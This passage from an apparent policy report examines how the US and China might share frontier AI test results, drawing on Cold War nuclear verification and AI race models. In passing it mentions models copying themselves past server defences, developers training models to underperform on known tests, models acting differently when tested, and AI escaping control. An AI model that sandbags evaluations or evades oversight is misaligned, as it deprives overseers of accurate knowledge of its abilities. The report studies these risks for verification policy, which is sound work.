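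Even the December statement showed foreign researchers that AI can find such weaknesses, and that they should look outside the newer American standards, which the findings don't affect. The companies accepted this because organisations needed a reason to switch to those standards quickly. A warning that a model could copy itself past a common server defence would likewise help defenders prepare, but also show attackers where to look.

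The secrecy may not last long. The joint statement points out that there are laboratories outside the United States, and endorses the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If Chinese models are only months behind, withholding a method could delay a rival by about that long.

### Reporting only whether a model crossed a threshold

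The simplest safeguard is for each country to report whether any of its models has crossed an agreed threshold, without giving a score. Arms inspectors have tried something similar with "information barriers", which show a yes or no while hiding a warhead's secret measurements.

This protects the exact score, the tasks and the model. It works well for replication, where the main question is whether a model can do it at all, but less well for autonomous research, because the dates of the answers reveal the rate of progress. If a country reported in March that a model could complete a week of research alone, and in July that a model could complete two weeks, its rival could work out that the ability had doubled in four months. The countries could limit this by using a single threshold and reporting only once a year, but annual reports would provide poor warning.

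A country could still misreport by lying, testing an old model, or making little effort to draw out the new model's abilities, and a bare "no" would give the other side nothing to check.

### Testing only open-weight models

If the two countries tested only open-weight models, neither would have to expose its secret ones, and each could easily catch false scores by repeating the other's tests. A developer might have trained its model to do badly on known tests of dangerous abilities, but evaluators could retrain their own copies to look for hidden abilities.

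Evaluators would still reveal how good they are at elicitation. If they published a clever elicitation technique, criminals could use it on the same model. The results would not cover closed or unreleased models.

### Secure test sites and cryptographic proof

The two sides could test closed models at a secure site without seeing each other's secrets. One method uses an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read. The developer loads its weights, the foreign evaluator loads the tasks, and the chip produces a signed statement identifying the software it is running. Both sides check the statement before the test begins. After the test, the enclave releases only the score. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations that kept test data private in this way.

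The weights and tasks would still be exposed to hardware flaws and to tampering by whoever had the machine. The two countries would also have to trust the same chips, many of which are American designs. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. The developer could also cheat by loading a weaker model than the one it uses. The chip would correctly identify the software, but nobody outside the company would know it was the wrong model.

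Cryptographic proof would remove the need for a shared machine. The developer publishes a fingerprint of its weights, much like a checksum. It then runs the evaluator's questions and returns the answers with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the model with that fingerprint produced them. The evaluator can check the proof without seeing the weights.

This protects the weights but reveals the questions to the developer and the answers to the evaluator. Making the proof also takes far more computing than running the model, which would make long agent tests on a frontier model very expensive. The proof covers only the model's calculations, so it wouldn't show whether the server the model attacked was properly defended, or whether a better prompt would have produced a higher score.

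A related method could hide even the scores. In 1982 Andrew Yao, now one of the leading figures behind CnAISDA, showed how two millionaires could find out which of them was richer without revealing their wealth. Two institutes could use the same kind of calculation to learn whether both countries had a model above a threshold, while keeping their scores secret. But the method doesn't check that the institutes enter their real scores.

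A rival that helped design any of these systems might build in a hidden way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in the open and paying people who find flaws in it. The designers would also be wise to avoid the older cryptography affected by the December findings.

### A trusted third party

If a third party such as Singapore ran the tests, it could release only what both countries had agreed to share. Neither country would see the other's model, tasks or logs, but the third party would see all of them. Its staff and computers would therefore be obvious targets for spies from both countries and elsewhere.

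If a country preferred to run its own tests, the third party could check a sample of the records. If an institute submitted 100 runs and had falsified ten, replaying 20 chosen at random would have about a 90% chance of including at least one false run. This would catch invented results but not poor elicitation, because the records of a half-hearted test would be genuine.

The third party also couldn't test a model it didn't know about. A country could submit its public models, let the inspectors examine everything they asked for, and still withhold its most capable research model. The danger would be greatest for autonomous research, because a laboratory can use an unreleased model to build its successor for months before the public sees either.

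## What do Cold War joint assessments show?

In the 1980s, American and Soviet scientists set up instruments around each other's nuclear test sites, measured each other's explosions and pointed radiation detectors at a Soviet warhead. Deep mistrust between two governments doesn't rule out joint measurement. In an earlier, less successful attempt in 1958, experts from both sides agreed on how to detect secret nuclear tests, but the agreement broke down within months because of new American data. The closest case between the United States and China, an exchange between nuclear laboratories, ended in 1999 after accusations of spying. The nuclear cases are an imperfect guide because AI is harder to measure than a bomb and private companies own most of it.

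### Geneva, 1958

By 1958 both superpowers were discussing a ban on nuclear tests, partly because radioactive fallout had alarmed the public. They disagreed about whether anyone could catch a country that kept testing underground. Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 20 August to study the question, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*.

The two sides had different expectations of the meeting. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) explains that the Soviets expected a treaty and thought the experts would just settle the details, while the Americans thought the experts would determine whether a treaty was feasible. The Soviet delegation included a very senior diplomat, while the State Department sent three fairly junior observers.

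The experts had very little data, because only one contained underground nuclear explosion had ever taken place, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada the previous September. (A kiloton is the explosive force of 1,000 tons of TNT.) To tell an explosion from an earthquake, they relied on the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, while an earthquake should first move it down at some of them. Western experts pointed out that at most stations someone could reverse the recording by switching a few wires, so they would not rely on stations staffed by the country under suspicion.

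The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he believed would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. The conference recommended a system based on Penney's compromise. It did not settle who could order an inspection when the network recorded a suspicious event. The West wanted an inspection for every unidentified event, and the Soviets wanted a veto over inspections.

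In October 1958 the United States carried out the Hardtack II test series. Only two of its eight underground explosions produced seismic data good enough to evaluate the planned detection network. On 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that earthquakes resembling an explosion of a given size might be ten to fifteen times more common than the experts had thought. The network would reliably identify explosions only from about 20 kilotons, rather than five. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, an American scientist tells officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than those from the earlier Rainier test.

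Another American physicist then calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough underground cavity could make its signal up to 300 times weaker. The Soviets asked why a country that wanted an agreement was spending money on ways to evade it. They also refused to consider the Hardtack data because the Americans had not used the type of seismometer the experts had specified. In the United States, opponents of a ban treated the same data as conclusive proof that nobody could verify one, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Arms Control*. A second technical group met in late 1959 and could not agree on a joint conclusion, so the Soviet, British and American delegations each attached their own.

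The 1963 treaty that followed banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

The new American estimates were far too pessimistic. An Air Force seismologist had told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s it was apparent that the real number was about zero. Richards and Zavales conclude that the network proposed in 1958 would have performed about ten times better than the United States required in 1963.

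The 1958 experts agreed on a conclusion but not on how to revise it. When one side collected new data alone, with its own instruments, the other had reasons to reject the data. A US–China finding about AI would need revising much more often, since a new model can overturn a result within months. The two countries would therefore have to decide beforehand which new tests would change their conclusion, who would run them and with what software.

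The failure did have one lasting benefit. The US government raised its funding for seismology from about $0.7 million a year to about $18 million, the level an expert panel recommended, for better instruments and research. The science of AI evaluation is immature in a similar way, and two governments that couldn't agree on a result could still pay for better tests.

### One tremor, three estimates

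The next long dispute was about the size of explosions. In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country ratified it for 16 years, though both said they were observing the limit.

American analysts estimated the size of Soviet explosions from recordings at distant seismic stations. They calculated a magnitude, m, from the strength of the waves and converted it into a yield in kilotons, Y, with a formula of the form m = A + B log Y. The constants A and B came from explosions of known size, mostly in Nevada.

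Richards and Zavales give three versions of the formula, and if the stations record a magnitude of 4.75, each version gives a different estimate of the explosion's yield.

| Formula | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|
| Early American estimate: m = 3.9 + 0.67 log Y | About 19 kilotons |
| Later estimate for Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | About 10 kilotons |
| Later estimate for the main Soviet site: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | About 2.5 kilotons |

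Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, while the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan lets them through. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test would therefore greatly overestimate the explosion's size. In 1977 an Air Force review panel accepted that its estimates needed correcting but, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests, recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, according to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*. From 1981 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also traced the accusations to a failure to account properly for geology.

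Officials added to the problem by misdescribing the uncertainty. American estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, which meant that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine, who favoured a complete test ban, reply that a 300-kiloton test would have less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below and an equal chance of measuring more than 600, so a country that wanted to cheat could not count on a low measurement.

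Analysts could also have reduced the error by combining independent kinds of seismic wave. If each of n methods is accurate to within a factor K, the combination is accurate to within a factor of K^(1/√n). If each method is accurate to within a factor of two, combining two methods reduces the factor to about 1.6, and combining three reduces it to about 1.5.

An AI institute could repeat the Air Force panel's mistake. If it always assumed, as a precaution, that a foreign model was more capable than its score indicated, it might later treat the difference between its own estimate and the other country's report as evidence of lying.

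### Seismic stations in Kazakhstan, 1986

A private American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), made the first breakthrough. On 28 May 1986 it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site. Cochran (1987), in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, recalls that NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. American and Soviet seismologists had the first station in Kazakhstan running on 9 July and all three running by the end of August, each about 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site.

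The Soviet Union wasn't testing at the time. When it resumed in February 1987, its government insisted that the stations be switched off for a short period around each test. A military official flew in to shut down and seal the instruments, and another had to come before the team could restart them. Delays in getting people back to the sites kept the stations off for about half of the first weeks.

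Cochran argued that this restriction need not defeat the project's purpose, which was to show that such a network could catch *secret* tests. For this, the team needed to know how much background noise there was and how well waves travelled through the local rock, and it could learn both things from earthquakes and industrial explosions. The stations also recorded American tests in Nevada, which helped to measure the geological difference behind the accusations of cheating. NRDC's preliminary analysis was consistent with Soviet compliance. Because of the shutdowns, the Americans also began to receive formal notice before each Soviet test.

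The Reagan administration was less cooperative. It would let the Soviet seismologists visit the proposed Nevada sites only if they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of its preferred measuring method. Otherwise they could stay for only seven days. The scientists had to choose the Nevada sites from slides, maps and rock samples in California. Private AI evaluators would likewise depend on both governments for visas and export licences.

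### The Joint Verification Experiment, 1988

The administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and a recorder measures how fast the cable shortens. The engineers calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock. Near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between the bomb and the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

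The Soviets doubted that CORRTEX would work if the other side was cheating, and American officials doubted seismology, so the two governments decided to try both methods on the same explosions. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough* dates the agreement to 30 May 1988. Both teams would use their own equipment at two tests, one in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan. The Nevada test on 17 August cost $25 million and was held solely for this experiment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. The Kazakhstan test followed in September.

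The Nevada result embarrassed the Americans. Van der Vink and Paine cite press reports that CORRTEX measured the American explosion at about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. TASS, the Soviet news agency, said that Soviet seismologists had measured 140 kilotons using the method that Washington had dismissed. American officials insisted that the test was within the limit, and they may well have been right, because CORRTEX had a stated uncertainty of about 30%. But they had treated high readings of Soviet tests as proof of cheating, and that was hard to maintain once they had to explain a high reading of their own.

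The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiments with bringing about ratification and says the final verification rules included both seismic monitoring and methods like CORRTEX.

Van der Vink and Paine are more critical. They cite a 1988 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which found that CORRTEX would not be significantly more accurate than well-calibrated seismic methods. CORRTEX also can't detect a secret test, because engineers have to know where to drill. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some people in the government considered this an advantage, because work on CORRTEX took time away from work on a complete ban. The Soviet side reportedly agreed to release the experiment's data, but the United States refused, so independent scientists couldn't check them.

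Both accounts are probably right. The experiment removed the official objection to the treaty, but the treaty only set a limit that both countries said they had been observing for more than a decade. A joint AI test could be used in the same way if officials examined only models that companies had already released, then cited the exercise as a reason not to discuss unreleased ones.

### A warhead on the Black Sea, 1989

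On 5 July 1989, the Soviet cruiser *Slava* anchored off Yalta with one nuclear-armed cruise missile in its launch tubes. The United States and the Soviet Union had been arguing over limits on such missiles, and American critics said nobody could verify the limits. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Cochran, 2011) describes seven attempts by American and Soviet teams to detect the warhead from its radiation. Cochran wrote at the time that the US government opposed the exercise. The head of a Soviet weapons laboratory also objected strenuously, but Gorbachev reportedly overruled him.

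The American team placed a germanium detector, which can distinguish gamma rays of very similar energies, about 70 centimetres from the warhead. The detector found both uranium and plutonium. Soviet helicopters carrying neutron detectors picked up the plutonium from about 70 metres away. Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (2009) explain in *The Black Sea Experiment* that the Soviet Navy already had this system, and Cochran later learned that the Navy had used such helicopters to spy on American ships.

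Two of the Soviet detectors failed to find the warhead. One belonged to an institute whose director had claimed that detectors could find warheads from kilometres away. The teams also agreed that a shielded warhead might be impossible to detect with any of these methods, which only pick up radiation the warhead itself gives off. Each side therefore learned the limits of its own instruments and something about the other's.

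The Soviets allowed the Americans ten minutes of measurement, and a KGB officer enforced the limit. By adding setup and calibration periods, the team collected about 24 minutes of data. It concluded that a recording this short could not reveal the warhead's design. Russian weapons laboratories later disputed this, and Cochran heard that scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, had worked out the general type of warhead by comparing the recording with a library of American designs. If that is true, a rival with a large stock of its own data can learn more from a measurement than anybody else can. A frontier AI laboratory might likewise learn much more from a replication test log than an ordinary reader would.

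The experiment probably did not change policy. In December 1989 General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, rejected a proposal to take tactical nuclear weapons off surface ships, partly because he saw no effective way to verify it. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would remove them anyway, and Gorbachev made a similar pledge eight days later. Both acted without a treaty or joint inspections.

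### Information barriers

After the Cold War, Russia and the United States wanted to prove that plutonium from dismantled weapons would never return to military use. They could not let international inspectors examine it freely, because its shape and exact composition were secret. From 1996 to 2002 they worked on this problem with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in the Trilateral Initiative. *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a conference abstract, counts 98 joint events over the six years.

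The working group first looked for an instrument that could not pick up anything secret, and didn't find one. It decided instead to use sensitive instruments behind an information barrier. The plutonium stays in a sealed container while detectors measure its gamma rays and neutrons. A computer compares the measurements with agreed limits, and the inspector sees only "pass" or "fail". Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, who ran the IAEA's side of the project, lists what the system had to establish:

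- The container holds plutonium.
- The plutonium is of weapons grade, with at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240.
- Its mass is above an agreed minimum.

The group chose not to try to confirm that an object was a real warhead or warhead part, because that would have required far more secret information. A plain lump of the right plutonium would therefore also have passed.

The country that owned the plutonium had to be sure the device would not leak secrets, and the inspectors had to be sure nobody had rigged it to show a pass. If either side built the device or had sole custody of it for long, the other had reason to distrust it. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a summary of a seminar with Shea and a former IAEA lawyer, lists this technical problem as unresolved.

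Politics did more to stop the project. A separate US–Russian agreement on plutonium in 2000 had already drawn attention away from it, and then the new Bush and Putin administrations lost interest. In 2002 the parties declared the work a success and left each country to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA, but no such negotiations took place. Shea and Rockwood, the two seminar speakers, argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the model agreement could still be useful.

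An information barrier would be harder to use for AI. In the Trilateral Initiative, the owner wanted to prove that something was in the container, so it had good reason to make the measurement work. A country reporting on its AI models would usually want to prove that a dangerous ability was absent, and the barrier would keep others from seeing that a test was half-hearted.

### The US–China laboratory exchanges

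The United States and China had a programme of their own in the 1990s. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) recounts how a State Department official asked the Energy Department in July 1994 to set up contacts with Chinese nuclear scientists. Three American weapons laboratories then worked with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, on arms control and on keeping nuclear material secure.

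Both sides gained from these contacts. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that American visitors saw nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities. They learned about the geology and depth of the test tunnels, which later helped the United States estimate Chinese yields more precisely. The same kind of information had been missing in the dispute with the Soviet Union. In return, the Americans shared their knowledge of how to account for nuclear material and verify arms control.

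On 25 May 1999 a House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen secret information on seven American warheads. The committee also criticised the laboratory exchanges, and the programme stopped. Di Capua (1999), writing from Livermore, defended the programme in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*, arguing that elaborate controls had limited what scientists could discuss from the start and that the benefits to American security were only just beginning. In *The Cox Committee Report*, Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) criticised the committee's findings more widely, including the allegations about stolen weapons secrets. The espionage case against Wen Ho Lee, a physicist at Los Alamos, later collapsed.

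None of this revived the exchanges. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reports that 15 years later the physicist Hui Zhang was still calling for them to resume, starting with "less sensitive activities".

Spying alone doesn't explain why this programme ended and others survived. The Soviet and American delegations in 1988 both included intelligence agents, according to the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004), and American and Russian weapons laboratories cooperated for more than 20 years. But both presidents had wanted the 1988 experiment and needed it for a treaty. No treaty depended on the Chinese exchange, so politicians could cancel it without losing much themselves.

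A shared AI assessment would face the same danger. American agencies have already accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, and a new accusation could end a testing programme that had nothing to do with it. Written records of every file they shared would help the institutes defend themselves, though Di Capua's defence of the nuclear exchange's controls did not save the exchange.

China's position has also changed. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026), who directed Los Alamos, describes China in the early nuclear exchanges as a latecomer "eager to learn" from a pre-eminent United States. In AI the two countries are only months apart, so China has less reason to accept an arrangement in which Americans do the teaching.

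### What the successes had in common

The scientists in the 1980s used instruments to measure how large an explosion was and to check whether a tube contained a warhead. These were narrow questions, and answering them didn't require agreement on whether nuclear weapons made the world safer. The scientists also had real explosions and a real warhead to measure, whereas the experts in 1958 had to extrapolate from one small test.

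The host always limited what its visitors could see. The Soviets switched off the seismic stations during tests and removed all but one missile from the *Slava*. These limits were acceptable because the visitors could still answer the question they came to answer. A Chinese institute could likewise withhold a model's weights from American visitors if they only needed to watch the model try to copy itself.

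Scientists had usually worked together on something smaller first. Cochran and his Soviet partner, Evgeny Velikhov, planned the Black Sea experiment on a flight home from a seismic demonstration in Nevada. Velikhov was also Gorbachev's scientific adviser, so he could take a proposal to Gorbachev, the only person able to overrule the military.

Political support was the most important factor. Gorbachev wanted a test ban and was willing to open secret sites to get one. The Trilateral Initiative had better technology and six years of preparation, but it lapsed when two new presidents didn't want it.

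### Where the comparison fails

A nuclear explosion has a definite yield, which the country that sets it off can measure from the radioactive debris. Scientists who disagreed about a seismic reading could, in principle, check it against that figure. An AI model's ability to replicate has no equivalent figure, since a better prompt or a larger computing budget may raise the score. Unlike a bomb, some AI models also behave differently when they are being tested.

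Governments owned the nuclear weapons, so when Gorbachev decided to show a warhead to Americans, the Soviet Navy had to provide one. Trump could not so easily order Anthropic or OpenAI to show an unreleased model to Chinese engineers, and the companies have commercial secrets that no weapons laboratory had. China's government has more influence over its AI developers, but it doesn't own most of them either.

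In the nuclear cases, Hiroshima had already shown the danger, and the scientists were checking whether a rival was keeping within a limit or could be caught exceeding it. A shared assessment of loss of control would first have to establish how serious the risk is. The argument over fallout in the 1950s may be a better comparison, because the danger at low doses was uncertain. The chemist Linus Pauling and the physicist Edward Teller, both Americans, had access to much the same evidence, but Pauling predicted more cancer deaths if tests in the atmosphere continued, while Teller concluded that smoking would shorten lives far more than fallout would.

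AI also changes faster than nuclear weapons did. The 150-kiloton limit meant the same thing in 1990 as in 1974, so the United States and the Soviet Union could take 16 years to agree on how to verify it. An agreed test of AI research ability might be too easy for the best models within a year.

AI is in some ways easier to assess than nuclear testing was. In 1988 each country had to fly in tons of equipment and drill deep holes to measure a single nuclear explosion. An American and a Chinese institute can download the same open-weight model and repeat a test as often as they like.

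## Would shared results make the two countries safer?

A shared test result can show officials how dangerous the technology is and how far ahead the other country is. Evidence of danger can persuade a sceptical government to slow down, but a government that learns its rival's position may cut corners to catch up or stay in front, mainly when the race is close and a small lead is likely to decide it. Sceptics in both countries also doubt that the other side would share honestly or act on what it learned. If a joint test finds low risk, both governments might take that as permission to go faster.

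### When evidence of danger changes a decision

As an illustration with invented numbers, take a government deciding whether to rush a powerful AI system into use. It gains 1 if all goes well and loses 9 if rushing ends in catastrophe. Waiting brings 0. If p is the chance of catastrophe, the expected value of rushing is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p.

The government should therefore rush only if it puts the chance of catastrophe below 10%. A sceptical government that puts the chance at 5% expects to gain 0.5 from rushing. If shared tests convince it that the chance is 15%, it expects to lose 0.5 from rushing, so it should wait.

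The evidence matters here only because it raises the government's estimate of the risk above the 10% threshold. A government whose estimate rose from 1% to 6% would worry more but still rush. Sharing the tests matters because Chinese officials might dismiss an American warning as an attempt to slow them down, but they would find it harder to ignore a result that their own engineers had reproduced.

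Rivalry raises the chance of catastrophe at which waiting becomes the better choice. Suppose that waiting lets the other country win, and that this counts as a loss of 1. If we ignore the danger from the rival's own system, the government now does better by rushing as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 20%, so a rise from 5% to 15% no longer changes its choice.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model this rivalry as two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. They set the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15% and vary how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be. If both fear it enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they fear it too little, both race, especially when they are nearly level, as the United States and China are. In between, each state may prefer to pause only if the other does, so the obstacle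 is trust. In a fourth case, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The researchers find that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, even though two of the seven work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

People may also respond less to risk than this arithmetic suggests. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of players chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player forward 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff, but added to the risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

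Players facing a 60% risk of a setback chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing a 90% risk. The difference from the 10% group was larger, so information may still matter at the lower risks in the illustration. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had, and falling behind also tended to encourage it, but these two findings come from exploratory analysis of 338 players and are weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction. The setback also hit only the player who took the risk, while loss of control could harm both countries.

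Knowing the danger may not stop even perfectly rational players from racing. In the model from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms in a large enough market race towards artificial general intelligence even though reaching it has negative expected value for them.

### Why knowing a rival's strength can raise the danger

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI and argue that rivals may be safer if they know less about each other.

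- Each team has a capability, x, somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than risk-taking.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everybody.
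- A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e is "enmity". At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower will not try to overtake if s(1 − e) is at least as large as s − Δ. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of at most

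s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e.

With maximum enmity and a lead of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With a lead of only 0.1, the chance is 90%. Halving the enmity lowers that to 80%.

If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can take more care because it can assume its rival is probably weaker. Weak teams still cut safety, but a weak team wins only when its rival is also weak. For two teams with maximum enmity and μ = 2, the formulas give a 42% chance of disaster when everyone's capability is public and 33% when it is private. If the teams don't know even their own capability, the chance is zero, because neither expects to gain enough from cutting safety.

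Armstrong and colleagues also found, as an exception, that public information can be safer than private information when enmity (e) is low and skill (μ) matters little. With e and μ both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% with public information and 78% with private.

In 2013 they thought AI researchers were close to the case with no information, which is the safest one, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. That case no longer applies, because companies have a good idea of what their models can do and public benchmarks show rivals much of it.

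### What changes when luck matters

The highest score always wins in the 2013 model, but a research team with fewer resources can get lucky. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If a state's score is ahead of its rival's by d, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)).

Here m is the "decisiveness" of the race, or how reliably a lead turns into victory. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, a 73% chance if m is 10, and near certainty if m is 100. As m increases without limit, the results approach those of the 2013 model.

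Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is safer than private unless the race is highly decisive. For one set of values, with enmity at 0.9, private information becomes safer when decisiveness (m) rises above about 6, the level at which a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. Below that level, a state gains little by cutting safety, so two states that can see they are level both take more care. With private information, a weak state assumes it is behind and may cut safety, because luck gives it a real chance of winning with an unsafe system.

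Their historical cases illustrate how information about a rival can either slow a race or speed it up. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built intercontinental missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40, while the Soviet Union had four. Credible Soviet figures might have prevented that race. But when the Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the United States saw that it was narrowly behind and hurried to launch its own within four months. These cases don't test the model, since many other things drove both races.

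In the basic version of both models, only the winner's precautions matter. Loss of control is different, because an AI system could escape from the country in second place. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed for disasters caused by the loser's carelessness too, the risk rose, partly because each state benefited less from its own precautions.

Nobody can measure m for AI. Companies have often overtaken one another within months, which suggests that a small lead does not yet do much to decide who stays ahead. Autonomous AI research could change that by letting the leader pull away. Scores on tests of AI research ability are already the most revealing kind to share, and they would then also give both countries the strongest reason to cut corners on safety.

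### What a rival reads into a warning

A government that warns of a dangerous ability may also reveal that it has an advanced model. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, studies this problem with two laboratories. One has verified evidence of a hazard and decides whether to publish a warning. The other decides whether to speed up its research. The warning proves only the hazard, but dangerous abilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so the rival also suspects that the sender is ahead. It speeds up only if it puts the chance of that at or above

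u = (c + h − L) / (H − L).

Speeding up is worth H to the rival if the sender is advanced and L if not. The rival gives up c to speed up, and expects to lose a further h from rushing once the hazard is confirmed. For example, if H is 6, L is 1, c is 2 and h is 1, the rival speeds up when it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that the sender is advanced. If h is 3 instead, the threshold rises to 80%. A warning about a more serious hazard is therefore less likely to make the rival speed up.

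Ding concludes that voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk of a shared accident if lowering that risk is the sender's only reward. Warnings sometimes make the rival speed up, but the sender would keep quiet if it expected this to outweigh the benefit. Other rewards can undo this result. If Beijing could trade warnings for lower tariffs, or Washington could use them to advertise American models, some warnings might do more harm than good. OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos "fear-based marketing", and a rival government could easily react the same way.

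### The case against sharing in Washington

In the race models, whatever the rivals learn about each other is true. Many Americans who follow China doubt that Beijing would share honestly or keep its side of a bargain. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a brief for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) advised officials to doubt that China would be restrained by any AI guardrails they could not enforce or verify. He wanted to judge the September summit by whether China kept its earlier promises, and pointed to signs that it was falling short on farm purchases.

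Kimmel, who supports talks, describes several failures behind such doubts. During Xi's state visit in 2015, each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. The agreement was short-lived and unenforceable because it depended on intent, which neither side trusted the other to judge. In 2022 China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. During the spy balloon dispute of 2023, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

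The 2015 agreement is a poor guide to parallel tests of an open-weight model, because each country can repeat the test without judging anyone's intent. It is more relevant to mutual recognition, where one side would have to trust that the other had tried hard to find a dangerous ability. The unanswered call is a worrying precedent for the new incident channel, because a government that suspected an attack, or was embarrassed by its own model, might not answer either. Engineers could exchange test results in calmer times, but China could suspend that exchange as it did the talks in 2022.

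Sceptics also fear that only the United States would act on the results. If joint tests found similar dangers in new American and Chinese models, and only American companies delayed their releases, a three-month delay could use up the whole American lead in public models. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute's warning that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Sharing results doesn't require anyone to stop, but American companies might face more pressure to do so, since state attorneys general are already investigating OpenAI.

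The United States may gain from the talks even if China gives up little. According to Chow, Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, told an Asia Society event in July that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going". This benefit doesn't depend on China keeping a promise, though its officials could still mislead their visitors.

Another view is that treating China as committed to a race may push it into one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country is substantially less likely to race if its rival holds back, and cites research that found no clear evidence that China was racing to build artificial general intelligence. That evidence dates from 2025, and the gap between the two countries' models has apparently narrowed since.

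### The case against sharing in Beijing

Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese observers think the United States proposes guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure and restrictions when the lead is large. On this view, Washington wants a safety agreement in 2026 because China has nearly caught up.

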